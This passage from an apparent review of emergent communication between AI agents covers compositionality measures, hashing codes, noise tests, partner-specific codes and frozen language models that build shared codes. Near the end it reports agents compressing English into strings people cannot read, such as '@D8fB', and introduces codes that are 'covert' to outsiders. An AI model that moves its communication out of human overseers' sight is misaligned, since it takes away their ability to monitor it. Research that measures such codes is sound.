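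The third test is not always reasonable. In *CtD*, Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2026) hold out combinations of concepts but not single concepts, because they believe that learning "red" and "triangle" cannot teach an agent "square". Agents can convey a new concept only if they can describe it in terms they already have. Mu and Goodman's unseen concepts in ShapeWorld are mostly new combinations, while those in the bird games are species absent from training, which a sender could still describe by size, colour or beak.

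Agents can fail to communicate new categories even when the images contain enough information to identify them. In an experiment from *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026), the sender saw one photograph and the receiver had to choose the matching category from five. After training on 80 categories, agents scored 27.5% on 20 new ones, where chance was 20%. Comparing the image features directly, without any messages, gave 50.2%. The agents had apparently learned a label for each training category. When they had to convey continuous properties of the same images, they scored 75.9%, where chance was 50%.

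New combinations also vary in difficulty. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, trained agents on objects with two attributes, using about 9,000 objects in each case, and tested them on new combinations. With 100 values per attribute, each value appeared in training with about 90 values of the other attribute, and accuracy was 92.7%. With 200 values, each appeared with about 45, and accuracy fell to 22.8%. Agents may therefore fail on a new combination, such as a red triangle, only because they saw red with too few other shapes in training. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, a study of neural networks in general, finds that larger models and more data are enough for networks to handle new combinations if training covers the range of tasks sufficiently.

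### Topographic similarity

Accuracy on new combinations shows that a code can be extended, but not how the code is structured. A code is compositional if the meaning of a message depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. The usual measure of compositionality is topographic similarity, which Brighton and Kirby introduced in 2006. It measures the extent to which similar meanings have similar messages.

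To calculate it, the researcher takes every pair of objects and records two distances. The first is the distance in meaning, for example the number of attributes in which the objects differ. The second is the edit distance between their messages, which is the smallest number of symbols one must insert, delete or replace to turn one message into the other. Topographic similarity is the Spearman correlation between the two lists, meaning the correlation between their rank orders. Here are three codes for four objects:

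| Object | Regular code | Free word order | Scrambled code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red triangle | ax | ax | ax |
| Red circle | ay | ya | by |
| Blue triangle | bx | bx | ay |
| Blue circle | by | by | bx |
| Topographic similarity | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Four objects form six pairs, of which four differ in one attribute and two differ in both. In the regular code, the edit distance always equals the number of attributes that differ, so the correlation is 1. In the scrambled code, the messages that are furthest apart belong to objects of the same colour, and the correlation is negative.

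The middle column shows a weakness of the measure. Every symbol keeps its meaning (*a* is red, *b* is blue, *x* is triangle and *y* is circle), but the order is reversed for the red circle. A receiver that ignores order can decode every message, yet the score falls to 0.5 because "ya" is two edits away from all the others. Chaabouni and colleagues constructed a code with a fixed order, in which each position carried information about only one attribute, and it still scored only 0.82 because one of the attributes took up two positions.

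The score also depends on how the researcher measures distance between concepts. Mu and Goodman's concept-trained agents scored 0.63 when they described single ShapeWorld objects and only 0.09 on the full range of concepts. For the second score, distance was the number of words that must change to turn one concept's logical formula into another's. "Red" and "not red" are close by this measure, but they pick out opposite sets of objects, so a good code need not give them similar messages.

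*Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) notes that researchers still use the measure widely. *From Signals to Structure* (2026) applies it to language-model agents that describe eight objects, which gives 28 pairs of objects.

Mu and Goodman also tried a more direct test. They trained a network to combine a sender's messages for two concepts, such as "red" and "triangle", into the sender's message for the combination, then gave receivers the network's messages for combinations it had not been trained on. In concept games, receivers scored 70% with these messages, compared with 84% with the sender's own messages and 56% with a message for the most similar concept. The code therefore had some patterns that the network could learn, though not always ones that people would expect. One sender's message for "yellow triangle" joined symbols from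 "yellow" and "triangle", but its message for "green triangle" used none of the symbols for "triangle".

### Do compositional codes generalise better?

Chaabouni and colleagues found little evidence for the intuitive idea that agents with separate signs for "red" and "triangle" cope better with a red triangle they have never seen. They ran reconstruction games in 141 settings, which differed in the number of attributes, values and symbols, and tested whether topographic similarity or either of two related properties correlated with accuracy on new combinations. At least one of the three correlations was significant at the 1% level in only four settings.

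Chance alone would produce about that many if no correlations existed and the three measures were independent. But most settings had at most ten runs, and with ten runs a rank correlation must reach nearly 0.8 to be significant at that level, so the tests could easily have missed moderate correlations. The individual codes are more convincing evidence. In one setting, codes with more than 98% accuracy on new combinations had topographic similarity ranging from 0.11 to 0.64, so a code did not need a high score to handle new combinations well.

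One of these codes, which was only partly regular, described two attributes with three symbols. The third symbol mostly identified the first attribute, and the second mostly identified the second attribute. When Chaabouni and colleagues kept only the third symbol and shuffled the other two between messages, the receiver still got the first attribute right 89% of the time. Keeping the first symbol as well raised this to 100%, so the first symbol resolved the remaining ambiguities.

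Chaabouni and colleagues found that compositional codes had an advantage when they trained new receivers to understand an existing sender. In this setting, the correlation between topographic similarity and the speed of learning was 0.87 for new receivers with the same design as the original. However, *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (2020) shows with hand-written codes that, depending on the task, agents can learn a non-compositional code at least as fast as a compositional one and generalise just as well.

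In *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, Auersperger and Pecina (2022) replied that the new combinations had been too easy. They made one value of each attribute rare by including it in only three training objects, as if agents had seen hardly any red things. Agents of the original design scored 91% on ordinary new combinations and 0% on those with the rare value. Agents with a modified attention mechanism scored 98% and 42%, and their codes had higher topographic similarity (0.83 compared with 0.53). No pair succeeded with the rare value unless its code scored high on at least one measure of compositionality. Auersperger and Pecina conclude that compositionality is necessary but not sufficient for good generalisation.

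The comparison tests the code and the network that reads it together. When Auersperger and Pecina supplied a regular code by hand, receivers of the original design still got only 44% right with the rare value, while receivers of their own design got 100%. A poor receiver can therefore fail even with a good code, and part of the difference between the designs probably does not come from the messages.

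Another reply is that the codes were compositional but the measures failed to detect it. Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, includes a study with Kenny Smith that was first published as *Compositionality with Variation Reliably Emerges in Neural Networks*. Senders in the study described simple sentences such as "Ollie loves Osgood". The smallest networks got 97.5% of ordinary new sentences right, and 73% of a harder set. Their codes had a topographic similarity of only 0.21, though even a perfectly regular code scored 0.62 in this set-up. Conklin attributes the low scores to features that natural languages also have, such as synonyms and flexible word order.

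The evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion of the review *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) that a fault in topographic similarity caused the missing correlation. Conklin developed four new measures of variation, which gave similar results. More regular codes generalised better early in training, but the relationship faded as the agents improved. Conklin also treats good generalisation as evidence that a code is compositional. That definition rules out a non-compositional code that generalises well, so part of the dispute is about what "compositional" means. The results themselves are compatible, because a code needs some regularity to work for new combinations, but beyond a certain point more regularity helps little.

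Recent work has moved towards training agents for such codes directly. *Math Takes Two* (2026) scores agents on new combinations from the start and allows them only eight symbols. Carmeli and colleagues train agents in two steps. The agents first see groups of objects that share one property, such as a blue circle and a blue square, and learn signs for properties. The sender then learns to combine these signs to describe objects such as a blue triangle. This gave perfect accuracy and perfectly compositional codes on several datasets, in some cases without training on the second step. However, Carmeli and colleagues set the length of each message to the number of properties it had to convey, so the agents' use of two signs for "red triangle" was partly a result of the design.

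## Codes that succeed without the concept

A receiver can pick the right picture almost every time even when no symbol corresponds to anything the pictures show. In the best-known demonstration, *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) trained agents on the dog-and-car game described earlier, then replaced the photographs with random noise.

The photographs came from 463 categories, such as beaver and bayonet. A network already trained to recognise objects turned each photograph into 4,096 numbers, and the agents saw only these numbers. The sender saw the target and the distractor, and sent one of 100 symbols. In the same-image game, the receiver got the same two photographs. In the different-image game, it got another photograph from the category of each one, for example a different beaver.

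Bouchacourt and Baroni trained agents for each game from 100 random starting points and counted a run as successful if it reached 80% on validation data. In the same-image game, 96 runs succeeded, compared with only 19 in the different-image game. They then tested the best run from each game on new inputs, where chance was 50%:

| Trained on | Tested on same images | Tested on different images | Tested on noise |
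|---|---|---|---|
| Same images | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different images | 98% | 83% | 87% |

The noise replaced the 4,096 numbers representing each photograph, not its pixels. Agents trained on different images did slightly better on noise than on new photographs in their own game.

The researchers also examined how the agents represented the photographs. Each network converts the 4,096 numbers into a representation of its own. For every pair of test photographs, they calculated how similar the two were in the sender's representation, in the receiver's and in the original numbers. They then correlated these lists of similarities:

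| Game | Runs | Sender and receiver | Sender and input | Receiver and input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same images | 96 successful | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Same images | 4 failed | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Different images | 19 successful | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Different images | 81 failed | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

In successful runs, the two agents' representations closely matched each other but not the input. Photographs of the same category became less alike, so the mismatch was not just the harmless result of agents ignoring differences they never need, such as those between two avocados. In the input, the similarity of same-category photographs was on average 1.94 standard deviations above that of a typical pair. In the sender's representation, it was 0.57 above after same-image training and 1.07 above after different-image training. The similarity of two avocado photographs fell from 0.82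 to −0.27, while that of photographs of a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

### What success on noise shows

The noise test alone doesn't establish Bouchacourt and Baroni's conclusion that the agents had not extracted any information about categories. Suppose the sender sends *a* if the target looks more like an animal than the distractor does, and *b* otherwise. Suppose also that the network measures "looks like an animal" with a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers. Two random lists will almost always have different sums, so a receiver that calculates the same sum will pick the right list, even though the code is about animals when the agents see photographs.

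The other results suggest that the messages carried some information about categories. To score 83% with different photographs, the agents must have used something that photographs of one category tend to share, even if only a typical background. Same-category photographs also remained more alike than average in the sender's representation. Success on noise shows that the code worked without recognisable objects, and the drift in similarity suggests that it captured categories poorly.

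Bouchacourt and Baroni suspected that the agents compared the two inputs instead of naming the target, for example by signalling whether it was the brighter or the darker one. To test this, they showed the sender 1,000 pairs of noise inputs, with each input as the target in turn. The sender's preferred symbol changed when the target was switched in more than 99% of the pairs.

A comparison code would produce this result, but a code of fixed names may produce it too. If a sender used 100 names equally often, two unrelated inputs would have the same name only 1% of the time. With two names, they would have the same name 50% of the time, so the result is stronger evidence of a comparison code if the sender used few of its symbols. A more decisive test would keep the target and change the distractor. The message would stay the same if it were a fixed name, but a comparison would sometimes have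 to change from "brighter" to "darker".

Hiding the distractors from the sender rules out comparison codes altogether. Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021), in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, did this in a game with 128 candidate photographs and 2,048 symbols. In some conditions, they altered each training photograph separately for the two agents by cropping it, changing its colours and blurring it. They also varied whether the agents shared the part of the network that processes images. Chance was 0.8%:

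| Training photographs | Image processing | New photographs | New categories | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Separate | 91.2% | 90.8% | 43.4% |
| Unaltered | Shared | 92.8% | 92.7% | 84.7% |
| Altered | Separate | 81.5% | 72.0% | 0.8% |
| Altered | Shared | 82.2% | 73.7% | 0.8% |

Here the noise was in the pixels. Agents trained on unaltered photographs could still identify noise images, so comparing the target and distractor is not the only way to succeed on noise. Training on altered photographs removed this ability completely, but also lowered scores on new photographs by about 10 points.

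Dessì and colleagues point out that failing on noise doesn't prove that symbols stand for categories, so they also measured the mutual information between symbols and category labels, divided by the average of the two entropies. With separate image processing, this was 0.58 after training on altered photographs and 0.50 after training on unaltered ones. These values look high partly because of the bias described earlier. With about 50,000 photographs, 1,000 categories and 2,048 equally common symbols, random messages would score about 0.51. The chance level is lower if some symbols are more common than others, and both codes scored significantly better than chance in a shuffling test.

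After training on altered photographs, one common symbol went with photographs of birds on branches, another with dogs indoors and a third with objects that glow in the dark. These groups are recognisable, but they don't match the labelled categories.

### Arbitrary hashing

Researchers use the term hashing for codes that assign messages to pictures at random, like the four-message code described earlier. The term comes from the method of identifying a file by a short code computed from its contents. To use a hash code, the agents only need a rule that both can apply to the same picture.

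Suppose the rule effectively assigns each picture at random to one of M equally likely messages. The sender sends the target's message, and the receiver guesses among the candidates with that message. To find the expected accuracy with N candidates, let each candidate be the target once. If three candidates share a message, the receiver has a one-in-three chance of being right for each, which adds up to one correct answer on average. The same is true of a group of any other size, so the expected number of correct answers is the number of different messages among the candidates.

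A particular message belongs to none of the N candidates with probability (1 − 1/M)ᴺ. The expected number of different messages is therefore M × [1 − (1 − 1/M)ᴺ], and dividing by N gives

accuracy = (M/N) × [1 − (1 − 1/M)ᴺ]

With two messages and eight candidates, this is (2/8) × (1 − 1/256), or 24.9%, about twice the chance level. The table adds two larger cases:

| Messages (M) | Candidates (N) | Chance level | Accuracy with random hashing |
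|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 12.5% | 24.9% |
| 128 | 128 | 0.8% | 63.4% |
| 2,048 | 128 | 0.8% | 97.0% |

The last row has the same number of symbols and candidates as Dessì and colleagues' game. Their agents scored 91% to 93% with unaltered photographs. A random code could score higher, so such scores don't show that the symbols describe objects.

Ben Zion and colleagues prove a more general result about the loss that agents minimise in training. If the receiver can learn any rule and the candidates are independent, the average loss in a reference game is

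Σ P(m) × E[ log(1 + K) ]

Here P(m) is how often the sender uses message m, and K is the number of distractors that share it. The loss depends on how often each message occurs, but not on which pictures it covers. Any code that uses all the available messages equally often is optimal, even if it assigns them to pictures at random.

In a reconstruction game, the corresponding loss is

Σ P(m) × Var(X | m)

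The variance measures how much the pictures X that share a message differ, so optimal codes for reconstruction group similar pictures. Ben Zion and colleagues prove only that some optimal codes for reference games do not group similar pictures, so a reference game may still produce a code that does.

Trained agents also departed from the theory. Agents in a reference game should gain from using many messages, but with handwritten digits they used only about 400, compared with about 2,500 in the reconstruction game. Their codes grouped similar pictures somewhat better than random codes would, perhaps because networks tend to treat similar inputs alike. The theorem describes which codes the task permits, so researchers still have to test which one the agents learned.

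### Why different pictures defeat a random code

Suppose the sender sees a picture of one beaver and the receiver must find a picture of another. If the code assigns messages to individual pictures at random, the message assigned to the target is unrelated to the one sent. The target is no more likely than any distractor to match the sent message, so accuracy is 1/N, however many messages there are. To do better, a code has to use something the two beaver pictures share.

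Ben Zion and colleagues analyse a game of this kind in which the receiver gets one picture from each category, and none is the picture the sender saw. The optimal codes maximise the mutual information between messages and categories. A sender and receiver can still succeed by using one arbitrary name for each category.

Making the distractors more similar to the target doesn't have the same effect. If both agents see the same target and all the distractors are from its category, the sender does best by sending different messages for different pictures in that category. The messages then carry little information about the category, although the game looks harder.

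Showing the two agents different pictures of the same concept rules out codes that assign a message to each picture, but not every code based on superficial features. If most beavers in the data appear near water, the agents could succeed by describing the water. Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents still scored 87% on noise after training with different images.

### Altering pictures and adding tasks

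Pairing different pictures of one category requires labelled data. In *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games*, Mihai and Hare (2021) looked for label-free ways to discourage hashing. Their sender described a small photograph with up to five symbols from a vocabulary of 100, which allows billions of messages. The receiver ranked 128 candidates from ten categories. On average, 13.7 of the candidates, including the target, belonged to the target's category.

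Mihai and Hare measured how many of the receiver's top five candidates belonged to the target's category, and the average rank of all the candidates in that category. A perfect category-based ranking would give 5 and 7.35. For near-perfect hashing, they give values of 1 and 60, but the 1 is too low. About a tenth of the other candidates belong to the target's category, so the four places after the target would include 0.4 of them by chance, which makes the expected count 1.4.

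| Image processing | Change to the game | Accuracy | Target's category in top five | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained beforehand with labels | None | 90% | 1.86 | 46.3 |
| Learned in the game | None | 94% | 1.50 | 57.1 |
| Learned in the game | Noise in sender's picture | 94% | 1.51 | 57.3 |
| Learned in the game | Rotation of sender's picture | 92% | 1.59 | 55.8 |
| Learned in the game | Separate alterations for each agent | 72% | 2.00 | 42.4 |
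| Learned in the game | Noise and rotation, and sender must identify the rotation | 72% | 2.05 | 42.9 |
| Learned in the game | Separate alterations, and sender must identify the rotation | 53% | 2.22 | 37.2 |

Without changes to the game, agents that learned to process images from scratch used something close to pure hashing. Adding noise to the sender's picture made almost no difference, presumably because the agents learned a hash that tolerates noise. Altering the pictures separately for each agent helped much more, as did asking the sender to identify the rotation of its picture, which is easier for a network that recognises the object. These results are averages over seven runs. An earlier version, *Avoiding hashing and encouraging visual semantics in referential emergent language games* (2019), trained only one model per condition and reported a score of 89% for the learned network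 in the unchanged game, so single runs can be misleading.

Even the best result, 2.22 out of 5, is far from a description based on categories. The messages also contained more than the category, since in the last condition the receiver ranked the target in its top five 92% of the time, compared with an expected 36% if the messages conveyed only the category. Mihai and Hare acknowledge that the additional information could be a meaningful attribute, such as colour, or a more robust hash, and their measures cannot distinguish the two.

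### Codes that work only with a familiar partner

A code can represent the right categories and still be useless outside the sender-receiver pair that learned it. With four categories and four symbols, there are 24 perfect codes, and nothing makes separately trained pairs learn the same one. If a sender and a receiver from different pairs each use one of these codes at random, they agree on a given category one time in four, which is chance level.

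To test for this, researchers train several pairs separately and then combine each sender with the receivers from the other pairs, without further training. Chauhan and Bera (2026) did this with 25 pairs in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*. In their simulation, an aerial observer sees which of four sectors contains a goal, and a ground vehicle must drive there. The observer could send one of four symbols at each step. The agents succeeded 98.0% of the time with their own partners, but only 14.4% of the time across all 600 combinations of unfamiliar partners. That was worse than the best scripted strategy without messages, which succeeded 24.2% of the time.

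If two codes differ only in their choice of symbols, translating one into the other should restore success. The best relabelling Chauhan and Bera found recovered only 17% of the loss. A control with shuffled data recovered 9%, so part of that gain did not come from a real match between the codes. The symbols carried information about both the goal's sector and the direction to steer. Different pairs may have combined the two in different ways, which would explain why relabelling did not help much.

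Agents can also come to depend on each other's habits in tasks without a separate message channel. In *NestRL* (2026), agents trained together always succeeded with their training partners but only 18.75% of the time with new ones. New pairs often failed even when both agents had learned to make the same recipe.

In *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, Cope and Schoots (2021) tried to prevent partner-specific codes by disturbing the channel during training. In their game, the sender and receiver first see three objects one at a time, and the sender sends one of five symbols with each. The sender alone then sees one of the objects again and sends a final symbol, and the receiver must identify that object. The first part of each game lets the agents establish a code to use in the second.

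Agents trained normally ignored this opportunity and learned a permanent code. Each agent learned both roles by playing with itself, and did so perfectly, but the average score with strangers was 39%, where chance was 33%. Cope and Schoots compared this with two kinds of disturbance, which they switched off when strangers met:

| Training | Score with strangers |
|---|---|
| Undisturbed channel | 39% |
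| Random relabelling of all symbols in each game | 96% |
| Random replacement of 30% of messages | 98% |
| Random replacement of every message | 49% |

Relabelling keeps the code consistent within a game but changes it between games, so the receiver has to learn each new code from the first three messages. The sender can keep using its old code, and it did not adapt when tested with random codes. With replaced messages, the sender must also detect which symbol the receiver got, and senders trained with 30% replacement usually did. But when the channel replaced every message, senders never learned to give the three objects different symbols.

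Replacing messages required additional training goals that rewarded consistency within a game. Relabelling needed only the ordinary training goal but took longer to train. Both methods need a game in which strangers can establish a code, which they can't do in an ordinary reference game with one message. The test in which both methods worked used only three objects, which the agents received as simple binary numbers.

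Messages that resemble what they stand for may need less prior agreement. In *Drawing with Strangers*, Kim (2026) had agents send simple line drawings of handwritten digits. The receiver had to find a different example of the same digit among ten candidates. Kim trained 16 separate groups of each size until agents were right 95% of the time within their own group, then tested them across groups. Accuracy across groups was 22.9% for groups of one, in which an agent communicated only with itself, and 89.8% for groups of 256. Giving the sender and receiver different examples of a digit therefore did not prevent partner-specific codes on its own, but training with many partners largely did.

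With small colour photographs, accuracy across groups rose from 15.7% to 46.0% as the groups grew from 1 to 64 agents, compared with 60% within groups. Training many senders with one receiver, or one sender with many receivers, helped much less than training many of both together.

Drawings from larger groups looked more like sketches that Kim had optimised only to resemble the target. Agents whose drawings were closer to these sketches also did better with strangers, but this calculation pooled groups of all sizes, so it doesn't separate the effect of resemblance from the effect of group size. The drawings still looked very abstract to people. Success with a stranger rules out a private code, but the agents had the same network design and learned from the same pictures, so strangers could still have come to rely on the same superficial features.

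### Which test exposes which failure

The table includes three failures from earlier sections: ignored messages, partly conveyed concepts and memorised labels.

| Failure | Test | Result if the failure is present |
|---|---|---|
| The receiver ignores the messages | Give it messages from other examples | Its answers do not change |
| The code compares target and distractor | Keep the target and change the distractor | The symbol often changes |
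| The code works without recognisable objects | Replace the pictures with noise | Accuracy stays above chance |
| The code is an arbitrary hash of each picture | Show the agents different pictures of one category | Accuracy falls to chance |
| The code conveys only part of the concept | Use distractors that differ only in the other part | The receiver cannot tell them from the target |
| The agents have memorised a label for each combination | Test new combinations of familiar attributes | Accuracy falls sharply |
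| The code works only between training partners | Combine agents from separate training runs | Accuracy falls to chance or below |
| Separately trained codes differ only in their symbols | Relabel the symbols, with a shuffled control | Accuracy between strangers recovers |

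## Language models that share a language before the test begins

Networks that learned to communicate only by playing a game together can succeed with unfamiliar partners only if their codes are not private. The same success proves less about language models. Two models that have never exchanged a message have still learned from much of the same text, so they share English, common abbreviations and habits such as numbering a list from its first item. If one writes "bl tri, top L", the other will probably look for a blue triangle at the top left. The message is informative, but the pair did not have to develop a code for it.

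Shared pretraining can make a receiver look as if it has learned a code when it has only guessed well. arxiviq's summary of *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* reports that models with different architectures could interpret compressed strings without practice. The compression shortened the text by up to 72.1% and preserved 99.5% of its meaning. A person could easily mistake such strings for a new language.

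Copies of one model also share their weights, so a string that suggests something to the sender probably suggests the same thing to the receiver. This applies to the number sequences that copies of GPT-4o exchanged and to the message boards that Eichhorn and colleagues gave to copies of one model. Comparing those agents with silent ones can show that the messages helped, but not that the agents had to learn what the messages meant.

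### A game between two frozen models

Anand and colleagues designed their reference game to leave little to guess. The sender was GLM-5 and the receiver was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model from a different company. Their weights were frozen, so they could learn only from the text in their prompts.

The objects were strings of letters, and the messages were strings of two symbols. After each round, both agents learned whether the receiver had picked the right object. Each agent's prompt could include a memory window with up to 19 earlier rounds. Each agent also had its own optimiser, which had no access to the other agent's prompt. From time to time, the optimiser sent some of its agent's scored rounds to a third model, Claude Opus 4.8, which proposed new instructions for that agent. The optimiser kept the new instructions if they worked better on a separate set of objects.

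In the first version, an object had four letters from an alphabet of eight, which gives 4,096 objects. A message had 12 binary symbols, which also gives 4,096 messages. Three symbols are enough to distinguish eight letters, so each letter could have its own three-symbol block. In the code that emerged, *z* was ggm, *j* was mgm, *v* was gmm and *x* was mmm, so the message for zjvx was ggmmgmgmmmmm.

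The second version had 216 objects, each with three letters from an alphabet of six, and messages of eight symbols. Encoding each letter in a separate block would take nine symbols. But there are 256 possible messages, so a code can still give every object its own message if it treats the object as a single number. Successful pairs numbered the letters from 0 to 5 and read the object in base 6. The digits for kbq are 3, 5 and 4, so its number is 3 × 36 + 5 × 6 + 4 = 142. In binary this is 10001110, which the sender wrote as wpppwwwp.

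The table gives accuracy on objects that the agents had not seen before. The last two columns come from a revised version of the system and include only successful runs:

| Condition | 4,096 objects | 216 objects, original system | 216 objects, revised (1 run) | 216 objects, revised, other prompt writer (4 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 12.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| No-codebook baseline | 58.9% | 5.6% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
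| Starting prompts, no memory | 33.3% | 4.1% | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| Prompts optimised without memory | 45.1% | 4.8% | 7.8% | – |
| Prompts optimised with memory, tested with it | 89.2% | 8.8% | 93.6% | 85.0% |
| The same prompts, tested without memory | 90.6% | 11.2% | 87.8% | 87.3% |

### What the controls rule out

The objects and messages used arbitrary symbols and had none in common, so the sender could not copy the object into the message and had no familiar words to abbreviate.

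The published prompts list the letters in a different order for each agent. If the order were the same, two models could arrive at the same code independently by numbering the letters as listed. In the successful run with Opus on 216 objects, the sender's list was x, z, j, k, q, b and the receiver's was x, b, j, q, z, k. The code follows the sender's list, so a receiver that numbered its own list would have been wrong about four of the six letters.

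Some of the code may still have come from habit. There are 720 ways to number six letters, and eight ways to choose the reading directions and which symbol stands for 1, so there are 5,760 rules of this type, or about 12.5 bits of uncertainty. If both models expect to read from left to right and treat the first symbol listed as 0, these shared habits remove 3 bits. The receiver must still learn how the letters are numbered, which is the other 9.5 bits. This calculation assumes that the receiver is looking for a base-6 rule, which was itself hard to discover.

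The no-codebook baseline covers a different shortcut, in which the receiver uses repeated blocks without knowing what any block stands for. If the first two blocks of a message are identical, the first two letters of the object must be the same, and the receiver can discard candidates that don't fit. By the same counting argument as for hash codes, the expected accuracy is the average number of different repetition patterns among the candidates, divided by the number of candidates. Eight random four-letter objects have about 4.7 different patterns, which gives 59%. Anand and colleagues simulated the strategy on the actual candidates and got 58.9%. A pair could therefore score 50%, four times the chance level, without sharing the code for any letter.

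The reported baseline for the 216 objects is 5.6%. By this calculation, twenty candidates drawn at random would give a baseline of about 21%, so most of the candidates presumably had the same pattern as the target. If most did not, the reported baseline is too low, but the successful runs are far above both figures.

With the starting prompts and no memory, the two models have no experience of each other, so their score measures how well they do using only what they already share. On the 4,096 objects, they scored 33.3%, almost three times the chance level but still well below the no-codebook baseline. On the 216 objects, their scores were close to chance, so habit alone helped little there.

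The held-out objects were new combinations of familiar letters, which rules out a memorised list of messages. The 4,096-object run used only 462 objects during play, and the test used 99 others that had appeared in neither play nor optimisation. In the 216-object game, the receiver has to calculate the answer because it cannot assemble it from familiar parts.

The agents might also have worked out the code afresh from the examples in their memory windows. To test this, Anand and colleagues cleared both the window and the rule that each agent carried over from its previous turn. Accuracy on the 4,096 objects hardly changed, so the optimised prompts must have contained the code. People can read the code in the prompts, but some of what the prompts say is wrong. The receiver's prompt includes a false warning that its table of blocks decodes the message mmmmgmgggmgg incorrectly. The table gives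 the right answer, xjbk.

Because Opus normally wrote both agents' prompts, its preferences could have led it to the same code twice. In four runs on the 216 objects, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the receiver's prompt, while the sender kept one that Opus had written. All four succeeded, with scores from 85.4% to 91.5%, which makes it less likely that Opus's preferences explain the shared code. But Opus and Sol have probably learned from similar text, and Anand and colleagues acknowledge they cannot tell how much of the codes' structure comes from what the models already knew.

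### Why some runs failed

The scores on the 4,096 objects appear to come from a single optimisation run per condition. Each score is based on three tests of the same prompts, so the scores show how much the models' answers vary but not how often optimisation would succeed. The results on the 216 objects suggest that optimisation can easily fail.

The original system scored at most 11.2% on those objects. As a positive control, Anand and colleagues put the sender's rule into the receiver's prompt, and accuracy rose from 6.0% to 96.8%. The receiver could therefore use the code but had not learned it. It had seen too few examples, since the memory window held only 1.17 successful rounds on average and none in 31% of rounds. With three successful rounds, a receiver that knew what type of rule to look for would identify the exact base-6 rule 69% of the time. The sender also contributed to the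 low accuracy, because 124 of the 216 objects shared a message with another object.

The revised system penalised the sender's optimiser for using one message for several objects, kept successful rounds in the receiver's window for longer, and optimised the sender first. The sender still settled on a base-6 code in only four of seven attempts. In one failed attempt, Opus proposed the right code, but it scored zero because the receiver was still guessing. Opus then banned the code and told the sender to use whatever convention its partner would most easily guess. This strategy relies on the shared habits that the scrambled alphabets were meant to make useless.

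Once the sender had settled, only one of ten runs in which Opus wrote the receiver's prompt succeeded. The other nine scored 14.1% on average. In one of them, the prompt treated the first three symbols as a block for the first letter. This rule is wrong but gives the correct first letter for 144 of the 216 objects. A receiver that uses the wrong rule can therefore score two or three times the baseline.

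Swapping the two models' roles also failed, because the sender did not settle on a code in either attempt. When the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the sender and GLM-5 the receiver, the sender's code was perfect, but the pair scored only 13.6%. The experiment shows that two different frozen models can establish a code this way, but it gives little reason to expect that any two will.

### One model in both roles

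Earlier games with frozen language models used the same model as sender and receiver. In one that Anand and colleagues describe, Llama-3-70B played both roles and could make its messages longer over time. Many objects ended up with the same message, which limited how well any receiver could do. In *From Signals to Structure*, the agents were also copies of one model, but with five different memory designs. They usually relied on lookup tables, and the memory design affected which codes they developed.

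Language models tend to recognise and prefer text that they generated themselves, so two copies of a model may favour the same code when a different model would not. Using models from different companies removes the shared weights, but not the shared training text. To measure the effect of the weights, a researcher could pair each sender with a copy of itself and with a different model, and test both pairs before they have practised. If the copies did better, the cause could not be a code they had learned together.

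### From English to short codes in GlossoGen

Agents can also develop a code while working on a task that they begin in ordinary English. *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform for studying this. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) describes the platform's main task, in which a cube-shaped alien called a Veyru falls ill on Earth. One agent can observe the alien's symptoms but knows nothing about treating it. The other is a doctor who knows the treatments but depends on the first agent's reports. The alien gets worse while they communicate, so long messages delay treatment. In another of the platform's tasks, Spot the Differences, agents likewise moved away from English over repeated rounds.

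*AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026) describes an experiment in which an instruction shrank from a full English sentence to "@D8fB" over several rounds. The other agent understood the string and acted on it. Nobody had told the agents to encode their messages, and they had no need to hide them.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that new languages emerged only when the agents had a reason to be brief, a strong enough underlying model, and a debriefing between rounds in which they could agree on conventions. The need for a debriefing is evidence that receivers were not purely guessing what abbreviations meant, because a receiver that could interpret every abbreviation unaided would not need to discuss them. But the debriefing may also have helped by making senders more likely to shorten their messages.

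The best evidence that the codes carry information is that the rescue task divides knowledge between the agents. The doctor cannot see the symptoms, and the agent with the alien does not know the treatments, so a pair that reliably succeeds must be exchanging facts. A single appropriate response to "@D8fB" is weaker evidence, because after several similar rounds an agent might respond the same way to any string. Replaying the string in a round that calls for a different response, as in the vervet experiments, would show whether the agent was responding to the string or repeating its usual action.

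New agents learned an existing language just by seeing it in use, and so did weaker models that could not have invented one. The code must therefore have been regular enough to learn without the original discussions. But the newcomers already knew English and its usual abbreviations, so comparing them with a newcomer that has seen no examples shows how much of the code must be learned.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also describe the languages as compositional and morphologically productive, meaning that agents could build new expressions from familiar parts. If a receiver understands such an expression the first time it appears, neither a memorised list of expressions nor a habit of taking the usual action explains its success.

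### Unreadable, informative or new

Reports about these experiments often conflate three claims: that people cannot read the messages, that the messages inform the partner, and that the agents have created a new language. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) distinguish two related properties of a code. It is efficient if it is more concise than ordinary language, and covert to the extent that outsiders find it hard to interpret.

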